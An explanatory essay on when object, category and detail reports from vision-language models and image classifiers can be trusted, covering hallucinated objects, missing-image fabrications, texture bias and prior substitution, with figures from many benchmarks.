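Ovis2-4B has the highest F1 of the 17 models, but its reports of a rare object would be right less often than those of PaliGemma2-3B, which misses twice as many objects. Two of the three methods choose absent objects that models are likely to report by mistake, so these false-alarm rates may be higher than they would be in other uses. When the absent objects are chosen at random, Ovis2-4B's false-alarm rate is 3.0%, and 24% of its reports of an object would be right if the object were in 1% of images.

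Reports of absence, by contrast, are almost always right in the example. The system answers no 9,410 times and is wrong only five times. But the object is so rare that always answering no would be right 99% of the time.

Checking each "yes" with a second system helps if the two make unrelated mistakes. In that case, if the second system had the same error rates as the first, 78% of the objects that both reported would be there. Real systems tend to share mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. A person can remove most of the false alarms by checking the 590 flagged images instead of all 10,000.

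### Why systems report absent objects

One proposed cause of these false reports is that models learn which objects usually appear together. Li and colleagues found that, for four models, 56% to 66% of the objects falsely reported in pictures with a dining table were among the ten types that most often appear with dining tables in the COCO dataset. Those ten types are an eighth of the 80 in COCO.

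POPE gives stronger evidence, because its three versions use the same photographs and the same questions about present objects. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B gave 60 false alarms on 1,500 random absent objects and 361 on 1,500 absent objects that often co-occur with those in the photograph. Some of the 361 may be correct reports of objects that the annotators overlooked. Neuhaus and Hein judged 9.5% of the labels for co-occurring objects wrong or ambiguous, which is about 142 questions. Even if the model answered yes to all 142, 219 false alarms would remain, more than three times the number for random objects.

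To find the source of the association, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the picture alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone, then compared the captioning models' mistakes with the predictions of both. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture had no fork. "Fork" was the word model's top prediction and was not among the picture model's top predictions. Captioning models that named absent objects more often tended to make mistakes that, like this one, matched the word model's predictions.

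Fabrications also increased for most models when the test captions contained pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. For the captioning model TopDown, the share of captions with a fabrication rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Together these results make learned associations the best supported of the proposed causes. People also fill in what a scene implies. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which viewers often reported seeing a moment of contact, such as a kick, that the researchers had cut from the film. They did so mainly when the footage that followed implied it.

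A second proposed cause is a bias towards answering yes. In AMBER's tests, the original LLaVA correctly answered no for only 4.4% of the absent objects it was asked about. Wang and colleagues suggest training on more questions whose right answer is no, because such questions may be rare in training data. Not all models now have this bias. On the corrected POPE questions, where the right answer is yes 43% of the time, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO answered yes 55% of the time and PaliGemma-3B 40%. A faulty method of reading a model's answers can also make it look biased. The misreading that Jayakumar and Thilak found raised LLaVA-1.5's measured share of yes answers from 45% to 76%.

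Asking several questions about each picture can stop a model's bias towards yes from inflating its score. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, credit a model with recognising something only if it answers yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. A model that always answers yes never passes, and one that answers at random passes one time in 16.

The third proposed cause is that a model relies less on the image as its description gets longer. Longer descriptions do contain more fabrications. When Li and colleagues asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", mPLUG-Owl's captions became nearly three times as long, and the share that mentioned an object not in the image rose from 25.4% to 76.8%.

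Much of that increase would occur even if the error rate per object stayed the same, because longer captions mention more objects. If each object mentioned has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, 14% of captions with three objects will contain a fabrication, as will 54% of captions with fifteen. But mPLUG-Owl's fabrication rate per object also rose, from 14.8% to 30.2%, which length alone can't explain. The model may have relied more on its own earlier words, or it may have named the obvious objects first and then moved on to doubtful ones. We can't tell which from these captions.

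Jayakumar and Thilak found evidence against the idea that models fabricate objects simply because they ignore the image. They measured LLaVA-1.5's attention to the image, which is the weight the model gives that part of its input when it produces a word. On 3,000 POPE questions, attention to the image was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. They also tried six corrections meant to tie answers more closely to the image, and none beat the unmodified model. However, the questions needed only one-word answers, so the experiment did not test whether attention fades over a long description. A model can also give a region high attention and still misread it.

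### Descriptions of images that were never supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and gave them to models without any picture. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added the kind of instructions evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. These were leading models in late 2025, so their successors may do better.

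The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any image, 200 times for each kind. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and those diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If an image failed to upload, the model could therefore invent an urgent diagnosis.

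Models can also score well on questions about images without seeing them. Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were removed. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists by more than ten points on new questions from the same benchmark, presumably because it had learned patterns in how the questions were written. High accuracy on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers depend on the image.

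A wrong image can cause the same problem as a missing one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on questions paired with a black image, an unrelated image from the same field or an image from a different field. The models answered as if the image supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. These rates are probably too high, because human checkers agreed with the automatic judge on only about 60% of the cases it flagged. Larger models did better. Within one family, the rate was 45% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest.

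Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training score. A model that ignores images entirely pays only this penalty:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. If the answer to questions about the colour of bananas is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" 5% of the time, the entropy without the picture is 0.20, which is the most that using the picture can lower the average loss. If the two colours were equally common, the limit would be 0.69. When the answer is easy to guess from the question, training therefore does little to make a model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no examples in which the image is missing or wrong and the right response is to point that out.

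They tested the explanation by retraining one model, which started with an error rate of 45%. Further training on pictures paired with matching questions raised the rate to 96%. Adding black images, for which the correct answer was that the image is blank, eliminated errors on black images but left the error rate at 92% for mismatched ones. When the training also included mismatched images, the overall error rate fell to 6%, but the model then declined to answer 22% of questions about valid images.

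The drop to 6% strongly supports the point about missing examples. The rise to 96% is harder to interpret, because the original model's rate rose to 90% without retraining when it was told to answer directly. Training on short answers may just have removed the model's habit of commenting on the image first.

A user who sees only the answer cannot tell whether it depends on the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses a comparison that is easy to copy: ask the question with the image and again without it. If the answers match, the first may not have come from the image. A match doesn't prove this, since the obvious answer is often correct. (Audio systems can likewise report speech or sounds that a recording does not contain.)

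### Missed objects

An object's absence from a description is weak evidence that it is absent from the picture. GPT-4V's descriptions in AMBER mentioned 67% of the objects that people had marked, and those of the other eight models mentioned 49% to 63%. Asking directly whether an object is present works much better. On the corrected POPE questions, the 17 models missed between 0.2% and 13.3% of the objects present.

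Those rates apply to fairly easy conditions. COCO covers everyday objects, and Wang and colleagues chose AMBER's images for their clear content and discarded those too hard to label. Neither benchmark reports separate miss rates for small, partly hidden or badly lit objects, so a user can't assume a 5% miss rate applies to a pedestrian at dusk.

The labels are also least reliable for objects that are hard to see. Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE and found that the original annotators had overlooked people in the background or behind glass, chairs hidden by a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in a salad. If a system misses the same objects as the annotators, its omissions count as correct answers.

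Small objects can disappear before a model interprets the image. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks each image to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, a spoon 100 pixels long shrinks to about eight pixels, less than the side of one square. Cropping the photograph around the worktop before asking about the spoon would preserve more detail. Newer systems also have trouble with tiny objects, which may partly explain Astra's low score for marking objects in satellite and aerial images.

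Vo and colleagues degraded pictures in steps, using blur, noise, compression and shrinking, until a model stopped recognising their contents. The same method can show roughly how poor an image must be before a particular system starts to miss a particular object. It does not reproduce occlusion or darkness, which require real pictures taken in those conditions. By the normal approximation, a hundred pictures known to contain the object would give the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points. Each combination of size, occlusion and lighting needs a separate set of a hundred pictures.

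Reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms. Dedicated detectors give each box a score, and users set the minimum score for reporting an object. Choosing between models can involve the same trade-off. Based on their POPE rates, switching from Ovis2-4B to InternVL2.5-26B-MPO when 100 of 10,000 images contain an object would find it in four or five more images and add about 1,500 false alarms. That might be acceptable when searching drone footage for a lost child, but it would make a shop's theft alarm useless.

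## When can the category a system names be trusted?

A system can find an object and still give it the wrong name. If it reports pears in a bowl of apples, it is right that the bowl holds fruit but wrong about which kind. Category reports therefore need their own error rate, because a system that rarely misses objects or reports ones that aren't there may still misname many of the objects it finds.

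Cell nuclei under a microscope are the clearest current example of objects whose category systems struggle to name. Rasheed and colleagues had six general-purpose systems mark the nuclei in tissue images and name the type of each. The best of them, Astra, scored 23.8, and the other five scored between 14.1 and 23.1. HoVer-NeXt, a program built for this kind of image, scored 57.1, and people scored 82.0. In the examples the team inspected, the systems could locate the nuclei but struggled to tell the types apart, particularly rare or subtly different ones. The published score combines errors in locating and naming nuclei, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from naming.

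Misnaming alone could produce a score this low. The score is a macro-F1, the average of each type's F1, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. Suppose there are four types and one makes up 90% of the nuclei. A system that finds every nucleus but gives them all the common name has an F1 of 94.7 for that type and zero for the other three. Its average is 23.7, although it located every nucleus and named 90% of them correctly. The real images may contain a different mix of types.

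Medical knowledge does not make up for a system's weakness at identifying cells. Astra scored 86.0 on general questions about medical images, where the human reference is 45.5. A good answer about what a disease does to tissue is therefore poor evidence that the same system can identify the cells on a slide.

### Broad, fine and rare categories

Every robin is a bird, so a system that calls a robin a wren has still got the broad category right. Accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the categories get finer. Suppose a system recognises 99% of birds as birds, puts 90% of those in the right family and gives 70% of those the right species. Its accuracy for species is

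0.99 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 62%

Users can rely on a broad category such as "bird" far more than on a specific one such as "robin", even when a system gives both in the same answer.

Measuring the drop requires scoring the same pictures at both levels. Scores from separate benchmarks are a poor substitute, since Astra did better on small differences between similar things than on general recognition, even though general recognition sounds easier. Comparing Astra with people is more useful. Its error rate on the small differences was 13.9%, while people's was 3.5%. The other five systems had error rates between 23% and 36%, so the choice of system matters a lot for this kind of content. However, these questions involve comparing and matching, so a system could do well on them without knowing any species names.

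Training makes networks less reliable on rare categories. If a network can't tell two moth species apart, and one supplies 95% of their training pictures and the other 5%, it gets the lowest average loss by giving the common moth a probability of 95% and the rare one 5%. It then names the common moth every time. Its accuracy is 95% on the same mix of pictures, but it misnames every rare moth, so a survey that relied on its labels would make the rare species appear to have died out.

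A network may not learn the subtle difference between a rare moth and a similar species from only a few examples of the rare one. How rare a category is in the training data depends on who collected the pictures, so even a dish that millions of people eat every day can be rare there. Vo and colleagues cite a study in which Liu and colleagues compared 16 vision-language models. The models classified and described Western concepts well but did poorly on concepts from Asia and Africa.

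A system's answer also needs more caution when it names a rare category than when it names a common one. As with rare objects, the common look-alikes are so numerous that if the system mistakes even a small share of them for the rare category, those errors can outnumber the real cases.

### Why a closed list forces wrong answers

A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't name anything outside the list. If an app's list covers 200 garden birds and someone photographs an escaped canary, which isn't on the list, the app will name one of the 200. Better training on those 200 species won't help, because the list doesn't contain the correct answer.

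The share of such inputs limits the accuracy that any classifier with that list can reach. If 8% of the birds that people photograph are missing from the list, no classifier can be right more than 92% of the time. One that is 95% accurate on the listed birds will be right in

0.92 × 95% = 87.4%

of cases. A held-out test made up of pictures of the listed birds would still show 95%.

Developers often add a cut-off, so that the program reports nothing when its highest probability is too low. This catches some unlisted objects, but softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, takes account only of the differences between scores. Suppose that a picture of a kettle gives the clothing classifier a score of −4 for "boot" and −9 for each of the other nine garments. All ten scores are low, but the probability of "boot" is

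e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 9) = 94%

which would pass most cut-offs. Adding a "none of these" label also helps, though it requires training pictures of other things, and developers can't collect examples of everything that isn't a garment.

Vision-language models don't have a fixed list of categories, so they can answer "some kind of finch" or say that they don't know. But a question can still limit the model to a list. If someone asks whether a bird is a robin or a wren, a model that accepts the choice will be wrong if the bird is a sparrow. An open question, such as "What is this, and how specific can you be?", leaves room for a correct answer.

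### Failing to recognise and failing to know

People often ask about a thing without naming it, with questions like "Where does this moth live?" or "Who designed this building?" A wrong answer may mean that the model misidentified the thing, or that it identified it correctly but got the fact wrong. In one example from Vo and colleagues, a model placed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. When asked whether the picture showed Mukden Palace, it said the building was the Forbidden City, which is in Beijing. In another example, a model agreed that a picture showed a pale tussock moth, which is native to Asia and Europe, but said that it came from the East Coast of North America.

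The team set out to separate such cases for four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plant and animal species. They had already removed yes/no questions and any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white picture. Each remaining question then went through a series of checks, which they call an attribution tree:

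1. Does the model recognise the thing? This is the yes/no check on one true name and three wrong ones, which the team drew at random from the same group, such as other mammals for a mammal.
2. If it fails, did it recognise the same picture before the researchers degraded it? If so, they blame the image. If it never recognised the thing, they label it an unknown entity.
3. If it passes, does it answer the original question correctly?
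4. If it answers wrongly, does it get the answer right once the question includes the name? A right answer now means that the model had the fact but failed to recall it from the picture. A wrong answer means that the fact is unknown to it.

The table leaves out the degraded pictures, since the researchers decided how many of those to include. Each range covers the four models.

| Outcome | Species | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
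|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but got the fact wrong even when given the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Recognised it, and got the fact right only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it and answered correctly | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Missing facts were usually the largest group. Going by the first row, the models recognised at least 73% of the species. That seems high for small models, but the check is easy to pass. If the picture shows a fallow deer and the three wrong names are otter, bat and seal, a model that recognises only "some kind of deer" will pass. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell a fallow deer from a red deer.

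Accepting a name is also easier than producing one. Some of the failures in the third row may be failures to name the thing, where the model accepted "pale tussock moth" as plausible but would never have produced the name. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the check with too coarse an idea of what it is looking at. Earlier work they cite offers a different explanation, that the model recognises the thing too late in its processing to look up the fact. Under either explanation, asking the model to name the thing before answering should help, and one of the earlier studies found that it did. This also gives the user a name to test, by repeating the yes/no check with close look-alikes instead of random alternatives.

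The researchers also tried to predict the type of failure before the model wrote anything. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, on the numbers inside the model and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. The best probe averaged 97.0 at telling a degraded picture from an unknown entity, compared with 31.4 for guessing. Predicting whether the model would recognise the entity was harder (86.7 against 74.5). The best probe scored 53.5 at telling a missing fact from one the model couldn't recall, compared with 49.8 for guessing.

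The probes' predictions then determined which remedy GPT-5 applied. If they indicated a problem with the image, GPT-5 repaired it. If they indicated that the model didn't recognise the thing shown, GPT-5 identified it. For a fact that the model couldn't recall, the model first named the thing and GPT-5 put that name into the question. For a missing fact, GPT-5 supplied relevant information. The original model then answered again. On a test set that included degraded pictures, accuracy rose from 5–12% to 40–47% on species and from 22–32% to 55–64% on the other questions. The gains ranged from 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points.

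These gains are weak evidence that matching the remedy to the failure matters. In most cases the largest part came from questions where GPT-5 supplied facts, and a small model should do better when a stronger one gives it relevant information. The main results don't compare matched remedies with randomly chosen ones, or with giving every remedy at once. The probes could barely separate the two kinds of factual failure, so the choice of remedy for those questions was often close to random.

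Repairing an image risks changing what it shows. When Rasheed and colleagues had Astra and an image generator brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, four pins became five and the lane number changed. An object might be easier to recognise in a repaired picture because the generator has drawn in what was likely to be there.

### Texture and shape

People recognise most objects by their shape, but early evidence suggested that networks do not, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. The review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes how two networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, did badly at naming silhouettes, outline figures and glass figurines, all of which keep an object's shape but lose its usual surface.

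In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks both recognised nearly all ordinary photographs of objects and close-ups of textures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was larger on edge drawings. The researchers noted that the networks might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar, since the networks had trained on photographs and had never seen a sketch.

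The next test used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 17.2% for VGG-16, all older networks trained on ImageNet. According to the paper's full title, increasing the shape bias improves accuracy and robustness, so networks that learn from pictures need not prefer texture.

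*MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological experiments for testing networks, reports that newer networks trained on much larger datasets have begun to show a more human-like preference for shape. But a network that prefers shape when the two cues conflict may still be unable to recognise an object from shape alone, and people were much better than networks at that in later experiments.

For *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) made 120,000 pictures of computer-modelled objects with the wrong surface texture, seen from many angles. People were much better than any network tested at naming the objects by shape. The gap was widest when only the outer contour showed the shape. Silhouette tests may therefore exaggerate how badly networks handle shape in ordinary pictures, where shading also reveals it.

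Broken outlines are another test of shape. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) found that 50 people could name objects accurately from a few fragments of contour, while models had much more trouble. The same team's conference summary, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), reports that the tests covered 1,038 networks and 12 everyday categories, including bananas and shovels.

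Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published the most recent comparison in *iScience* in September 2026. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* ("AI has serious weaknesses in recognising shapes"), they tested people and more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur with no outline, or filled the picture with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the overall outline. No network matched the human pattern of results across all conditions, and every network did worse than people when the silhouette was the only cue.

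In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the shapes easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes (a type of worm). All four are among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so the networks could probably only give labels from that list, which has none for "a pattern of crosses".

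Networks trained on pictures together with text came much closer to people's accuracy overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. Neither dpa-AFX nor Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026), a broadcast report on the same work, gives accuracy figures, so they don't show how large the gap between networks and people was or how much the text helped.

Training captions may explain why text helps with names more than with shapes. University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes vision-language models that recognise everyday objects but struggle with apparently simpler tasks, such as identifying geometric shapes. Katherine Storrs, one of the researchers, suggests that the training data contain plenty of named objects but few captions that describe the size, shape and position of lines. Training on a caption such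 as "a cat on a sofa" teaches a model to match the word "cat" to the image, which it can often do from the fur.

Leading models can also miss an overall shape. One picture in HumanSightBench has a panda hidden in zigzag stripes. Su and colleagues asked four models three times each what animal was in the image, and none answered "panda". Qwen-3.8-Max answered "cat" every time. Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once, Kimi K2.6 answered "tiger" twice and "cat" once, and Seed-Evolving answered "tiger" twice and "fox" once.

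All 12 answers get the species wrong but correctly identify the animal as a mammal. The researchers think the models relied on local cues, such as the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes, without putting together the whole silhouette. The answers alone can't confirm this explanation. The researchers also chose the picture because all four models failed on it, so it doesn't show how often models make this kind of mistake.

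### Is texture a less reliable cue?

A system can use a different cue from people without being less accurate. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as "shape at a fine scale". The magazine adds that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. A square object 100 pixels wide covers 10,000 pixels, of which 396 are on its edge. Texture can also be the better cue for distinguishing similar categories. Leopards and jaguars have similar outlines, and their spot patterns are one of the easiest ways to tell them apart.

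The pictures with conflicting cues are also poor evidence of unreliability, because they have no correct answer. A cat-shaped thing with elephant skin is neither animal, so a network that labels it "elephant" reveals which cue it relies on but doesn't make an ordinary mistake. Failures on silhouettes and broken outlines are real errors, because those pictures do have correct answers. How much these errors matter depends on the pictures a system will be used on. In clear photographs of ordinary objects, texture and shape nearly always agree, so a network can identify the object from either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), which compares 86 vision models, argues for systems that combine the two cues rather than choosing between them.

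The difference matters most when the texture disappears and the outline survives. At dusk or in fog, a person can still recognise a cyclist from a rough silhouette, and a network that depends on surface detail may not. Anyone deciding whether to trust a category report should therefore check whether the picture shows the surface of the object clearly, since a picture that looks easy to a person may be hard for the system. (Networks can also rely on the background, which causes errors when a familiar object turns up in an unfamiliar place.)

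A person checking a network's labels should catch more of the errors it makes by relying on texture than a second network trained on the same photographs would, because people look mainly at shape. Tiny or blurred objects, however, are hard for both people and networks.

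## How accurate are details that nobody labelled or asked about?

Training does the least to make learned systems report incidental details correctly. A system that correctly identifies a tea towel in a kitchen photograph may leave out its frayed corner, or describe the corner as tea towels usually look. Asking directly about an omitted detail often recovers it, but helps much less when the system describes how a familiar object usually looks instead of what the picture shows.

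### Why training does little to preserve a detail

Training rewards a network for predicting labels or captions, so a detail matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. The most that using a detail can lower the average loss is

gain = H(caption | rest of picture) − H(caption | rest of picture, detail)

where H is again entropy, the measure of uncertainty. Suppose that half of all kitchen photographs show a kettle, and that captions mention it in 60% of those. If nothing else in the picture gives the kettle away, detecting it lowers the average loss for that part of the caption by 0.27. Now suppose that 5% of the photographs show a frayed towel, and that captions mention the fraying in 1% of those. Detecting the fraying lowers the loss by 0.0015, about 180 times less. For a classifier whose labels never mention fraying, the gain is zero unless frayed towels happen to go with one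 of the labels.

Networks often keep more than this minimum, because the edges and textures that help them recognise a towel can also carry information about its corner. But a system can still omit or misreport a detail that its network has kept.

A camera records an incidental detail, such as a frayed corner, in the same way as the main subject. Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin argue in *On the Epistemic Value of Photographs* (2004) that photographs are valuable as evidence because they carry information about how things look, through an objective link between scene and picture. If the corner had been intact, the photograph would have looked different, whether or not the photographer noticed. People can therefore use an old holiday photograph to check something that nobody cared about at the time. Photographs do lose details to blur, darkness or low resolution, but an unusual detail is no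 more likely to disappear than an ordinary one of the same size and contrast.

A report can be tested the same way, by checking whether it would change if the detail changed. "A tea towel hangs from the oven door" would be the same whether or not the towel was frayed. A transcript likewise leaves out the speaker's tone of voice. Researchers can run the test by altering one detail of a picture and asking the system about it.

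### When the usual answer replaces the visible one

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, ran this test on things that models know well. They added a third leg to pictures of 23 birds and a fifth leg to pictures of 68 mammals. They also changed car and shoe logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. Two further sets contained optical illusions, some altered so that the well-known answer was wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

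The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Many earlier tests used yes/no questions that contained a false statement, so a wrong answer could have come from the wording.

The five models tested, all leading systems in early 2025, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. But they averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the main test, ranging from 13.88% for GPT-4.1 to 20.25% for o4-mini.

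| What the models had to count or judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of an animal with one too many | 2.12% |
| Rows or columns of an altered game board | 2.26% |
| Parts of an altered logo | 6.13% |
| Stars or stripes on an altered flag | 9.25% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.44% |
| Pieces on an altered chessboard | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered (yes/no) | 50.87% |

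The models' average accuracy falls to 11.4% without the illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. On average, 75.70% of the models' answers matched the usual one, such as four legs for a puma. This is *prior substitution*, reporting what is usually true instead of what the input shows.

The perfect scores on unaltered pictures are weak evidence that a model counts legs, because a model that recognised a puma and answered "four" without using the legs would also score 100%. A wrong answer of four for a five-legged animal also does not prove that the model relied on the usual number, because it could have counted carefully but missed a leg.

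Two further experiments make prior substitution the better explanation. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" to the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, although the stripes were the same. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%. Some of that gain could come from the picture being less cluttered, but clutter can't explain why adding a name lowered accuracy.

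The misleading pattern can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented the grids, so the models couldn't have memorised them, yet 56.02% of the wrong answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells. A system checking a sheet of nearly identical parts for one defect could fail the same way.

The team also looked for where the detail is lost. A vision-language model has an encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which produces the answer. A simple classifier trained on the encoders' output got the leg question right 95.26% of the time. The output therefore contained information about the extra leg, and the language model probably failed to use it. Outsiders can't inspect the five commercial models, so this result presumably comes from open models and may not hold for the commercial ones.

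People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the changes are easy to overlook in a hurry.

Newer models do much better. The website AnotherWrapper (2026) lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first on this benchmark, with 83.6% as of 21 October 2026. The site collects published scores, so the test conditions may differ from those of 2025. The benchmark has also been public for more than a year, long enough for developers to train on similar pictures. I still think the score is good evidence that 17% is out of date for the best systems. But Seed 2.1 Pro still gets about one question in six wrong, on details that are easy to see once someone looks for them.

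In the *Object Counting Benchmark* (2026), run by the computer vision company Roboflow, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% in November. These scores are for ordinary counting and don't show how well the models count when the visible number differs from the familiar one. Rasheed and colleagues did include the altered pictures in their evaluation of Astra, but published only scores that combine several benchmarks.

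Current systems can also misread text, even though it is the content they report best. One HumanSightBench question asks for the word in a jagged speech bubble. The word is "cirto", which isn't a Spanish word. Su and colleagues asked Astra, Seed-Evolving, Qwen-3.8-Max and Kimi K2.6 three times each, and all 12 answers were "grito", which is Spanish for "shout". The researchers attribute this to the bubble's shape, which suggests shouting, but as with their hidden panda, the example doesn't show the cause or how common such errors are.

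Anyone transcribing an unusual surname or looking for misprints needs the exact letters on the page. If a system silently corrects the spelling, the error is hard to catch because it looks more plausible than the right answer. Detecting counterfeit logos is a similar problem, since it depends on noticing differences from the usual design.

### How much a direct question, a crop or a closer look helps

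Asking directly about a detail did little to improve accuracy on the altered pictures. When Vo, Dang and colleagues asked questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models answered correctly for every original picture but for only 25.11% of the altered ones. Guessing at random would have scored 50%. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, improved their counts slightly. Showing them examples of five-legged pumas first didn't help, and some models replied that the examples looked wrong.

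Repetition is also a poor check. Average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point over five runs of each experiment. Agreement between several models is weak evidence too when they could all be giving the usual answer.

Enlarging the picture barely changed accuracy either. The researchers tested each picture at three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels on the longer side. Zooming in helps when a detail is too small for the system to register, like the distant spoon that shrinks to eight pixels, but the fifth leg of a puma that fills the frame is already large enough.

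Removing the surroundings was the most effective remedy Su and colleagues tried. It more than doubled accuracy, though the models still got 62% of the questions wrong. Cropping can have a similar effect if it cuts out whatever makes the object familiar. For the speech bubble, that would mean cropping to the five letters and asking for them one at a time. The study did not test this approach, so it is reasonable to try but unproven.

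The models seldom cropped pictures themselves. When o4-mini had tools for cropping and zooming, it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%. It was right more often when it spent longer working with the tools. A user can crop the picture first instead of relying on the model to do it.

As models without tools reasoned for longer, their accuracy on part of the benchmark rose to about 40%, then fell. The fall doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes errors, because the models may have reasoned longer on harder questions. Training on counting seems to help more. Models built with counting in mind, such as Molmo-72B, averaged 36.02% and gave the usual answer less than half as often. Size alone did not help, and in two families of open models the larger ones tended to do worse.

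All of these remedies were tested on models from 2025, so the size of each gain may be different now.

### Restored and enhanced pictures

Image generators can also replace an unusual detail with the usual one. While making their test pictures, Vo, Dang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, and it often drew the normal four. This is more dangerous in a program that repairs photographs, because the user wants to see what was really there.

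When Rasheed and colleagues had Astra brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result had pins on a lane that had been empty and different text on a banner, as well as the fifth pin and the changed lane number. Astra wrote the instructions, and a separate image generator, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, produced the picture. A dedicated restoration program given the same photograph left all of these details unchanged.

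The team scored restoration with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the repaired picture with a clean original, pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ average squared error)

Over a range of repair tasks that included haze, motion blur and darkness, Astra averaged 17.7 decibels (dB) and the specialist 30.7 dB, where higher is better. Those scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 33 and 7 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The four other general-purpose systems that the team could score on this task were all between 17.2 and 17.5 dB, so switching to one of them would not help.

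However, these scores don't measure invented details. A restoration that kept every detail but was 33 levels too bright everywhere would score about 17.8 dB, close to Astra's average. A picture of 600 by 400 pixels that was perfect except for one invented pin, covering 300 pixels and 100 levels off, would score about 37 dB, well above the specialist's average. The 13 dB gap shows that general-purpose systems reproduce pictures much less accurately, but checking whether the number of pins has changed requires comparing the picture with the original.

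Judging how good a picture looks won't reveal a wrong detail either. Astra scored 86.2 at assessing image quality, slightly above the specialist's 84.9, and still produced the altered bowling alley. Sharp edges and natural colours make a picture look good even if the lane number is wrong.

A restored picture still looks like a photograph, so viewers may trust it like a real one, even though its invented parts would have looked much the same if the scene had been different. The altered details might not matter in a family album, but Rasheed and colleagues warn that they would be critical in medical imaging. The safest practice is to keep the original and check any important detail against it. If the original is too dark for anyone to read the lane number, the number in the brightened version may be a guess, and a vision-language model reading that version can only repeat it.

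### What descriptions leave out

Models omit a lot when they describe something without being asked a specific question, and a good description of the main subject doesn't guarantee that the rest is accurate. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,038 crowded images, including street scenes, documents, charts and screenshots. Each image has a checklist of about four essential facts and six details that models tend to get wrong. For a screenshot of a computer desktop, one essential fact is that a phone emulator covers part of the main window, and one detail is the number 28 on the calendar icon at the bottom of the screen.

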